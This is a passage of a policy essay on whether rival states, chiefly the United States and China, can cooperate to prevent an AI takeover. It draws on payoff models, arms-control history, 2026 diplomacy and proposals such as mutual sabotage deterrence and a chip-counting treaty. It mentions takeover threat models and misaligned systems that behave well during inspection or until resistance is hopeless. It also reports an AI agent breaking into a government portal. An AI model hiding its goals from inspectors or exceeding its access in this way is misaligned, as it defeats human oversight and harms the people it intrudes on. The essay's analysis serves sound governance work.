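These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out anything a government might gain by continuing alone, which would raise the trust it needed to cooperate. But the model separates two forms of cooperation that Hinton's objection tends to combine. A government gives up little by sharing a safety technique, so R is close to zero and it can cooperate with a rival it hardly trusts, but it may fear a large R if it delays its most capable systems. Hinton's optimism is reasonable if shared research is enough to make AI safe. If researchers also need several extra years, rivals have to agree to a delay, which is a much greater sacrifice.

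T also depends on what a leader believes. A leader who thinks an AI takeover is impossible has a T of zero and will never hold back to avoid one, however trustworthy the rival is.

### What the two presidents believe

In September 2026, Donald Trump phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference, and told the audience that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

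He was milder in November, after his party's losses in the midterm elections. He told the television programme *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The interviewer reminded him that some industry leaders see a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump answered that China would have the technology anyway and that the risk was manageable and less real than people claimed. In the model above, he has a large R and a small T, and he expects the rival to continue whatever he does.

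Xi Jinping's views are harder to determine. His speech opening the 2026 World AI Conference contained his first known public reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. DigiChina's *Forum* collects reactions from specialists on Chinese technology policy. One of them, Rebecca Arcesati, notes that "control" has meant several things in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She thinks it is unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about misalignment. Another, Xiaomeng Lu, says that Beijing treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and takes it more seriously now that they are approaching the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is sincere or a bid for international influence.

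In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a close race makes both teams less careful. If Lu is right about the timing, the effect of catching up is more complicated, because a country that builds its own powerful systems also has more reason to ask what they might do.

When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). Three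 days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

This mixture of rivalry and cooperation looks much like what Hinton predicted, except that the leaders found common ground on military AI, where he expected the least. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two governments have also set up a dialogue closer to his proposal, which is meant to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. These forms of cooperation require little of either government and have a low R. Neither government has offered to slow its own AI development because of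 the shared danger.

Companies also make decisions about AI. In March 2026 Hinton himself complained that technology companies think about short-term profits and not about where AI is leading (Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*). A government's interest in preventing an AI takeover restrains companies only if the government acts on it.

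### What a shared threat does to groups

Hinton's objection draws on a common belief about human nature. Ronald Reagan once asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, and Gorbachev said it would. Researchers call this the common-enemy effect, the tendency of people or groups to cooperate more when they face a shared threat. The economist Kris De Jaegher reviews the research in *Common-Enemy Effects* (2021). The idea appears in several disciplines, and the enemy can be another group or a natural hazard. In economists' game-theoretic models, whether a threat produces cooperation depends on what each side gains by helping and what it can get by leaving the work to others.

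The most famous experiment took place in 1954 at a summer camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues chose 22 boys aged about 11, all white, Protestant and middle class, who did not know each other. They divided the boys into two groups, the Eagles and the Rattlers, and kept the groups apart for about a week. Then they held a tournament in which only the winning group got prizes. The groups insulted each other, burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins.

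Bringing the groups together for meals and films did not help, and the boys threw food during the meals. So the researchers arranged problems that neither group could solve alone. They cut off the camp's water and blamed vandals, and they pretended that a truck had broken down so that the boys had to pull it with a rope. Hostility faded over several days of such tasks. After the tournament, 6% of the friends the Rattlers named were Eagles, and 8% of those the Eagles named were Rattlers. By the end of the camp, the figures were 36% and 23%.

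Sherif credited the improvement to shared goals. He distrusted shared enemies as a remedy, because uniting two groups against a third may only produce a larger conflict.

The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It followed 22 very similar boys at one camp for a few weeks, with no comparison group. The psychologist Michael Billig argued in 1976 that the camp really contained three groups, because the adults had more power than either group of boys and had engineered the conflict between them. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), Gina Perry describes an earlier attempt in New York State in 1953, where the boys had made friends before the researchers split them up. The staff tried to provoke a feud with thefts and vandalism, but the groups didn't turn on each other. Some of the boys suspected the adults, and Sherif stopped the experiment.

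The two camps suggest that people unite against a common enemy only if they can identify it. The Oklahoma boys never identified the powerful third party that had set them against each other, while some of the New York boys did. People who blame each other for unemployment or a failed military operation might likewise miss the part AI systems played.

People may fail to unite even against an obvious threat. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a fund to prevent a simulated climate disaster. If the group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they risked losing everything. The table shows what each student could expect to keep if everyone paid an equal share and if nobody paid.

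| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups cooperated more when the threat was bigger, as the common-enemy effect predicts. But half of them failed even when failure meant they would almost certainly lose their money, although they had no enemies in the group, knew the exact odds and could see what everyone was paying. This result is discouraging if leaders think the chance of an AI takeover is nearer 10% than 90%. The comparison is inexact because governments would be risking their countries, which is far more than the €40 each student risked.

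Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) ran a similar experiment in which some groups did not know how much they had to contribute to avert a disaster. Groups that knew the amount usually succeeded, but cooperation collapsed when the amount could be anywhere within a range. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. This suggests that cooperation on AI will be difficult, since nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people can no longer control it, and each developer can hope that the limit is a little higher.

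A shared threat can also set people against each other. During the Czech lockdown of 2020, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues let 2,186 people reduce an anonymous stranger's payment without gaining anything themselves. Participants first prompted to think about Covid-19 reduced foreigners' payments more, especially those of people in Asia. The virus threatened everyone, but people could blame the country where it first appeared.

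In this respect, AI is more like the virus than like Reagan's aliens. Unlike aliens, who would arrive from outside, a dangerous AI system would come from somebody's laboratory, so fear of AI can easily become fear of the country building it.

### How often states stop a rising power

Balance-of-power theory predicts that when one state grows strong enough to threaten the rest, the others will arm themselves or join forces until they can hold it back. The standard examples come from Europe, where coalitions eventually defeated Napoleon and, in the twentieth century, Germany. If states reliably responded to each other this way, one might expect them to respond to AI the same way.

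In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and eight colleagues used eight case studies to check whether balance-of-power theory holds outside modern Europe. The cases cover more than 2,000 years and include the systems that Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin came to dominate. The researchers found no general tendency towards balance, since one state dominated its neighbours about as often as several states kept each other in check.

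They argue that threatened states failed to unite partly because each hoped that others would take on the burden of resisting. Leaders were often unsure which neighbour was the most dangerous, and many could not copy the reforms that had made the rising state strong. Empires' inability to administer what they had conquered did more to stop their growth than opposing alliances did.

In the third century BCE, Qin was the strongest of seven large Chinese states. The other six formed alliances against it several times, the last time in 241 BCE, but they also fought each other for land, and Qin broke up the alliances with bribes and separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BCE it conquered all six, one at a time. Qi, the last to fall, had not helped the other five when Qin attacked them.

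The study covers only a handful of systems, and historians can dispute which periods count as balanced. Its rising powers were also states that other rulers could hope to bargain with or serve, which may have made surrender more tempting than it would be with AI. But the finding means we can't assume that potential victims will unite just because it is in their interest. The limit that stopped many empires might also be weaker for AI, because an AI that can copy itself would not need to find loyal governors.

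In *Unanswered Threats* (2006), the political scientist Randall Schweller uses politics inside states to explain underbalancing, the failure of a state to respond adequately to a growing threat. A government has to be both willing and able to act. Its willingness depends on whether the country's elites agree that the threat exists and what to do about it. Its ability depends on whether society and its elites hold together, and on how much the government fears losing office if it asks for sacrifices.

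France in the 1930s is one of Schweller's main cases. It faced Nazi Germany while its left and right were close to open conflict, and some on the right said they would prefer Hitler to Léon Blum, the Socialist prime minister. His theory in effect links premise 2 to premise 4, because the divisions that prevent a country from passing limits at home also prevent it from resisting a danger from outside.

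Some historians and political scientists reject this reading of the 1930s. Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy (2008) argue that British leaders understood the German threat well and made concessions to gain time to rearm. A government might respond cautiously to AI for a similar reason if it expected better safety methods within a few years.

The concept also depends on hindsight. Historians can call the French response inadequate because Germany conquered France in 1940, but nobody can yet say whether governments are underreacting to AI, because nobody knows how great the danger is. Schweller's theory does predict that a country whose leaders disagree this deeply about a threat will respond slowly even if the threat is real.

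### Threats to all of humanity

Nuclear war is a closer comparison for an AI takeover than Qin, because it threatens everyone, while Qin threatened particular states that could each hope to be spared. Security scholars use "macrosecuritisation" to mean many states coming to treat something as a shared danger that justifies exceptional measures. In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), Nathan Sears asked why this so often fails.

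He answers that it requires agreement among the great powers, and that their rivalry works against this. Leaders can describe the same danger as a threat to humanity, which calls for joint control, or as a threat to the nation, which calls for getting the technology before the enemy does. After 1945 many scientists and some officials saw the atomic bomb as a threat to humanity, and governments discussed placing atomic energy under international control. But the national view won, and the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads.

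People describe AI both as a danger to all humanity and as a matter of national rivalry. In 2023, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. American talk of a race with China reflects the national view. Sears argues that the national view can prevail even when the danger is known and undisputed. American and Soviet leaders continued their rivalry even though they knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

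Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines this problem through the history of nuclear weapons. Lock-in means that a technology becomes hard to give up once people have organised other things around it, as armies and alliances have done with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the article for the point that states have grown complacent. Because no nuclear war has happened so far, they behave as if deterrence will work forever, though it is almost certain to fail in the long run.

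Nobody knows the yearly chance of nuclear war, but if it stayed at 1%, for example, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 63% over a century and 95% over three centuries. The chance would approach certainty over longer periods unless the yearly risk kept falling.

Rendall and colleagues fear the same complacency about AI. If systems behave well for several years, companies and governments may conclude that the alignment problem was exaggerated, and lock-in could follow quickly as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on those systems. But the nuclear record also offers some hope. Leaders who failed to remove the danger still took many smaller steps to reduce it, including the information on weapon locks, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

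### Why AI may be a harder case

People may find it harder to unite against AI than against nuclear weapons, because restricting AI means giving up some of the benefits of products that write letters, find tumours and earn large profits. Few people get any everyday benefit from a nuclear warhead. If AI became dominant slowly, it might do so through a long series of convenient decisions, without there ever being an enemy to unite against.

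Experts disagree about whether an AI takeover is possible, whereas after Hiroshima nobody doubted that the atomic bomb worked. Leaders can therefore believe whichever forecast suits their other aims. They may also get little warning, because a capable misaligned system would have reason to behave well until resistance was hopeless. The shared threat would unite people most strongly after AI had openly seized power, when they would have the fewest means left to resist.

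In other ways, AI is an easier danger to unite against than nuclear weapons. People can learn from AI failures that fall well short of catastrophe. They can learn less this way about nuclear arsenals, and governments kept many nuclear weapons accidents secret for decades. AI developers have also joined calls for limits, which missile makers seldom did.

### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on 20 September. It found that 73% worried AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Slowing AI development would be a good thing according to 55%, and a bad thing according to 13%. Asked which mattered more, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

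It is much less certain that the incidents caused this worry. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a difference small enough to be chance in a poll of this size. Majorities of both parties had already told YouGov in May and June, before the attack, that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times. The pollsters worded their questions differently, but there is no sign in the results of a sudden change of opinion over the summer.

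American voters do seem to rank their fears differently from their president. Slightly fewer than half told AP-NORC that competing with China was highly important, while a far larger share said so about keeping AI under human control. In the model's terms, many voters have a larger T than R. That would help Hinton's case if voters set policy directly. The poll also covers only the United States, and China does not hold competitive elections.

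The incidents had a more visible effect on people close to the industry. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were direct responses to what their own systems had done. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports.

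Evidence that a shared danger unites people is harder to find among heads of government. Trump called the danger a hoax in September, when the Hugging Face attack was already public, and softened his tone only after losing an election. This suggests that voters influenced him more than the incidents did. According to DigiChina, Xi warned about technology escaping control in January, months before the attack.

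Kitsch Liao, who studies China at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, is pessimistic about how much governments will learn from smaller failures. He told VOA that people will keep dying from AI mistakes "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He was speaking of military AI, where people would still be in charge after the error and could change course. A successful AI takeover might leave them no such chance, so governments would have to learn enough from smaller failures beforehand.

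## Whether rivals can make agreements that hold

Leaders who take the danger of AI seriously still need a deal they can rely on. Suppose the American and Chinese presidents both believed that an AI race could end in a takeover and wanted to stop. Each would have to ask whether the other had really stopped, because a government that carried on in secret might gain a lead that nobody could reverse.

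### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explained why such promises are hard to believe. A court can make a company pay for breaking a contract, but no court can do that to a great power, so others can rely on its promise only as far as keeping it serves its own interest. This commitment problem, which Goldstein applies to people and AI, can arise between two states even if neither is aggressive or has misunderstood the other.

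The table shows what an agreement not to build superintelligence might be worth to one of two states. The numbers are invented and are the same for the other state.

| | Its rival keeps the agreement | Its rival cheats |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the agreement | 6 | 0 |
| It cheats | 10 | 2 |

Both states prefer an agreement that holds, worth 6 to each, to an open race, worth 2. But they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by cheating whatever the other does. A state that cheats gets 10 instead of 6 if its rival is honest, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival cheats too. So neither trusts the other's promise, and they race. A sincere government can't earn trust by saying it is sincere, because a dishonest one would say the same.

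States that expect to deal with each other for decades have another reason to be honest. In this example, a state that cheats gains 4 once, then loses 4 in every later period because its rival stops cooperating, so a state that cares about the future does better by not cheating. But if the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others permanently, they could not punish it later. Rivals who believe AI will give one side a decisive advantage therefore have one less reason to cooperate.

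### What verification changes

Inspections can make honesty pay even if the states don't trust each other. Let d be the chance that a state catches its rival cheating in time to restart its own programme. Both states then race and get 2 each. Cheating on an honest rival is worth

10(1 − d) + 2d = 10 − 8d

Honesty towards an honest rival is still worth 6, so cheating is the worse choice against such a rival once d is above 50%. Verification also protects an honest state from a dishonest rival, because the state now gets 2 when it catches the rival and 0 only when it does not.

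| Chance of catching a cheat in time | Value of cheating on an honest rival | Value of honesty towards a cheat | Trust needed to keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 60% | 5.2 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 75% | 4 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 6% |

A state does better by being honest if the probability that its rival is honest is above the figure in the last column. With a 75% chance of detection, a state can do better by keeping the agreement even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat.

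Verification can also reduce what a state gains by cheating undetected. If inspectors reliably find large secret data centres, a state can hide only small ones, and undetected cheating might be worth 7 instead of 10. A 20% chance of detection is then enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Inspectors don't have to find everything, as long as they find any project big enough to matter before it produces a superintelligence.

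Governments may refuse inspections even if they would work, because an inspector who can check what a data centre is doing might also learn how to copy a model or attack the building.

### From the Baruch Plan to arms control

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for controlling atomic energy. It drew on an American report by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who doubted that inspectors could police separate national programmes. They wanted an international authority to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous factories. If nobody else was allowed to mine uranium, any national mine would be evidence of cheating. Baruch added a rule that no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

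The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with states first banning and destroying atomic bombs and inspections following. It also wanted to keep the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out because the Soviet Union did not consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

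Each proposed sequence of steps left one side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to stop its own work and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could look for a secret Soviet programme, which did exist. Historians disagree about whether either government meant its offer seriously. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so perhaps no wording would have produced an agreement.

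Hostile superpowers later made agreements that lasted. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 tightly limited each side's defences against long-range missiles and lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which lasted until 2019, abolished a whole class of land-based missiles, and the two sides destroyed almost 2,700 of them.

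Fujimoto and Benz connect these treaties to the end of American superiority. In the 1940s and 1950s the United States was far ahead and tried to stay there. By the early 1960s it had lost much of its advantage, and neither side could expect to win a nuclear war. Both kept building bigger bombs, missiles with several warheads and better defences, which made deterrence less stable. Arms control then removed or limited the weapons that caused the instability.

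The superpowers could also count what they had agreed to limit. Satellites photographed missile silos and radar stations, and inspectors took measurements where photographs weren't enough. The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz report that inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

By the 1980s, a small violation of a nuclear arms treaty brought little advantage. In 1983 American satellites found a giant radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied breaking the treaty until 1989, when it agreed to dismantle the radar. One radar could not protect the Soviet Union from thousands of warheads, so the United States could stay in the treaty while it protested for six years.

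The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1972, went much worse. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, including the work on smallpox. The same government largely kept a treaty on weapons its rival could count, but massively violated this one, which covered work that could pass for medical research. Two treaties can't prove a general rule, but the contrast suggests that being able to check compliance mattered more than goodwill.

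### Which of these conditions AI meets

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | ABM and INF treaties | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between rivals | American monopoly | Rough parity | American lead, with China close behind |
| What inspectors could count | Mines and factories | Missiles, silos and radars | Chips and data centres, but not software |
| Cost of being cheated | Possibly decisive | Usually small | Unknown, possibly decisive |
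| Who builds the technology | Governments | Governments | Mostly private companies |

Hardware is the part of AI that comes closest to meeting the conditions, because few factories make the most advanced chips and the largest data centres are difficult to conceal. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says. A missing chip would then be suspicious in itself, like an unauthorised uranium mine.

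Inspectors would also want to know what the chips were doing, because the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a small record of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a full account of its training runs. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check the records against the account. A secret training run would leave records that the developer couldn't explain.

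Companies can rent chips abroad, so counting the chips in a country does not show how much computing power that country is using. In November the United States moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to build its own chip industry, The Straits Times reports. If China succeeds, a future agreement will have to cover factories that no foreign supplier can monitor.

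Software is much harder to verify than weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent test that detects harmful behaviour before it happens. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a neural network do, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Warheads give off neutrons even if their owner wants to hide them, but a misaligned model might behave perfectly during an inspection. A thief or a government can also copy a finished model onto a few storage drives.

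Better software would gradually undermine limits on hardware. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take 12,500 in two years and about 200 in six. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithmic improvements to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips could therefore work for several years, but probably not indefinitely.

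The balance between the United States and China also does little to help them agree. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, says the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Near-parity in nuclear weapons helped the superpowers agree because neither could gain much by pulling ahead. In AI, both sides may still think they can win, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race makes the teams less careful.

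Negotiators also have less time. The talks that produced the ABM Treaty took two and a half years, long enough for AI companies to replace their leading models several times. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for full AI arms control. They see more immediate use for confidence-building measures, in which states share information and cooperate to reduce risks without agreeing to limits.

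### The agreements of 2026

The European Union has the strongest of the year's measures. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models that could cause large-scale harm, which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

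For companies that sell in Europe, this partly solves the commitment problem, because one authority can hold all of them to the same rules. It helps much less with rival states. The Act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a company could keep its most powerful model out of the European market.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). An auditor makes it more likely that someone will notice a company cutting corners, but the accord is voluntary and the law does not punish a company that breaks it.

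The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. They held their first AI dialogue shortly before 24 September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and Xi then ended their summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). In statements issued afterwards, both governments promised another exchange by or in November and a channel for warnings about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). These are political promises with no penalty for breaking them.

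By the time Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their governments had agreed only in principle to explore a system for notifying each other of incidents. It was still unclear what the system would cover or how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which incidents to pass on. He said both would probably need technical staff to do this.

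Much would depend on the threshold. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if it crossed the border, but might not meet Chan's. A government worried about loss of control would most want to hear about this kind of early warning.

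The presidents' understanding that people should stay involved in major military decisions is similarly vague. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or only approve the whole operation. If approving the whole operation is enough, Hill and Gerras's hurried officer, who approves fifty strikes as one plan, would satisfy the agreement. The Centrum.cz article also notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems.

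Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint, but he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports.

Even agreements about older and more visible weapons are in trouble. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note. In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026), but a declaration doesn't limit any weapons. American and Chinese military officials have been talking regularly, with two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November and a meeting in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters. Still, in December,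 days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a memorandum on preventing accidents was making slow progress, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

An optimist could reply that arms control also started small. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the ABM Treaty nine years later. McGuire thinks the AI talks could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, although he says the talks' results so far may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. If AI keeps improving at its present rate, waiting nine years for a treaty may be too long.

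### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some writers think rivals could restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and hidden interference in training runs, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power stations, and finally bomb the data centres. On this view, the threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying.

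The proposal avoids the commitment problem because a state that threatens sabotage only has to watch its rival and be able to do enough damage. It does not have to believe anyone's promise. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat already exists, because data centres are large, fragile and hard to hide. They want governments to make the threat more stable by explaining how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

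The threat works only if a state can notice the project in time and stop it. Suppose it has an 80% chance of noticing and a 60% chance of success if it acts. That gives it a 48% chance of stopping the project, but deterring cheating in the payoff table requires more than 50%. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and bombing a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

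Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied to MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025). Any such scheme is difficult because a bid for superintelligence, unlike a nuclear attack, can be mistaken for ordinary AI research until late in the process. A state that acts early may attack a harmless company, and one that waits for proof may act too late.

Sabotage could also make loss of control more likely. States that expected attacks would have reason to spread their AI across many hidden sites, protect its power supply and let it repair itself, all of which would make a misaligned system harder to switch off. But the tools for disabling a rival's AI might also be useful against an AI that had escaped human control. MAIM deters governments because they have cities and economies to lose, but it has no obvious way to deter an AI system that can copy itself and does not care what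 happens to any country.

### A negotiated slowdown

The alternative is an open agreement to develop AI more slowly. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed a global convention to govern an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite both as examples of calls for international restrictions or a moratorium on the most advanced AI.

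A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 shows how detailed such limits might have to be. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. Owners of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep it in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods, because these would let people do more with the chips they were allowed to keep.

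In terms of the payoff table, the register raises the chance of catching a cheat, while the low limit means a small hidden cluster cannot achieve much. But the parties would need to monitor researchers as well as machines, and satellites cannot detect ideas the way they can detect heat or power lines. Rendall and colleagues doubt whether states would accept monitoring intrusive enough to verify a ban.

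The Baruch Plan failed over who would give up what first, and a slowdown also raises that question. If the United States and China both stopped now, China would be agreeing to stay behind. If China were allowed to catch up first, the United States would be giving up its lead in return for a promise to stop later. Negotiators could try to exchange concessions in small steps, for instance by letting China buy more American chips for data centres that inspectors could visit. Each side would then risk little at each step, so neither would need to trust the other much.

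A temporary agreement would be enough for supporters. If alignment researchers need five more years, a treaty that fails after six will have given them enough time. A treaty that only slowed the race would also be worth having, provided that the most careful developers were not the only ones to obey it. Rendall and colleagues add that joint safety research might succeed even if every plan to restrict AI failed, because it would make whoever built superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it.

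### Why division might protect people

The argument about AI dominance treats human division as a danger, but unity has dangers too. An authority strong enough to stop everyone else from building AI might use that power to rule them. Katzke and Futerman fear that the winners of a national race might do this in their own country. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government could last far longer than past dictatorships, because its people could not compare their lives with life abroad and its rulers would not have to worry about falling behind foreign rivals.

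Rivals also expose each other's failures. On 28 April 1986, radiation set off alarms at a nuclear power station in Sweden. The Soviet government had said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl two days earlier, and announced it only that evening. Something similar can happen with AI. According to VOA, it was Australia that said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal there. An organisation that ran all advanced AI and also investigated its accidents could more easily keep them secret.

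Relying on a single AI project would also create a single point of failure. Suppose every project has a 10% chance of producing a system with a dangerous hidden flaw. With one project, there is a 10% chance that all the world's advanced AI is flawed. With five independent projects, the chance that at least one system is flawed rises to 41%, but the chance that all of them are falls to 0.001%. Five projects are much safer if sound systems can contain a flawed one, but one careful project is better if a single misaligned system is enough to take over. Real projects are less independent than this, because developers copy each other's methods and train on much of the same data.

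This is a serious objection to any plan for a single world authority over AI, including an AI version of the Baruch Plan, which would have put one authority in charge of dangerous nuclear work and failed. It is a much weaker objection to agreements on limits, which do not require one ruler. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their own governments, armies and most of their weapons under the ABM and INF treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material in more than 180 states without governing any of them. The two treaties even depended on division, because each side had its own satellites and a strong reason to report what the other was doing.

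Independent governments that watch each other and keep an agreement are divided in a different way from governments that cannot agree at all. Under such an agreement, people could still bargain jointly, as they would need to in Mohseni's model, where rival suppliers lose their leverage over AI by undercutting each other. Chip-makers, for example, could remain separate companies in separate countries and still obey a common rule about what they sell.

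Stricter limits on AI development take more power to enforce. Governments could monitor a few hundred giant data centres without interfering much in anyone's life. Under a rule that covered every cluster of more than 16 chips, inspectors would enter universities and small companies, and restrictions on research would give officials a say in what scientists may study. A looser rule would threaten liberty less, but it would stop working sooner, as better software allowed smaller clusters to train the same models.
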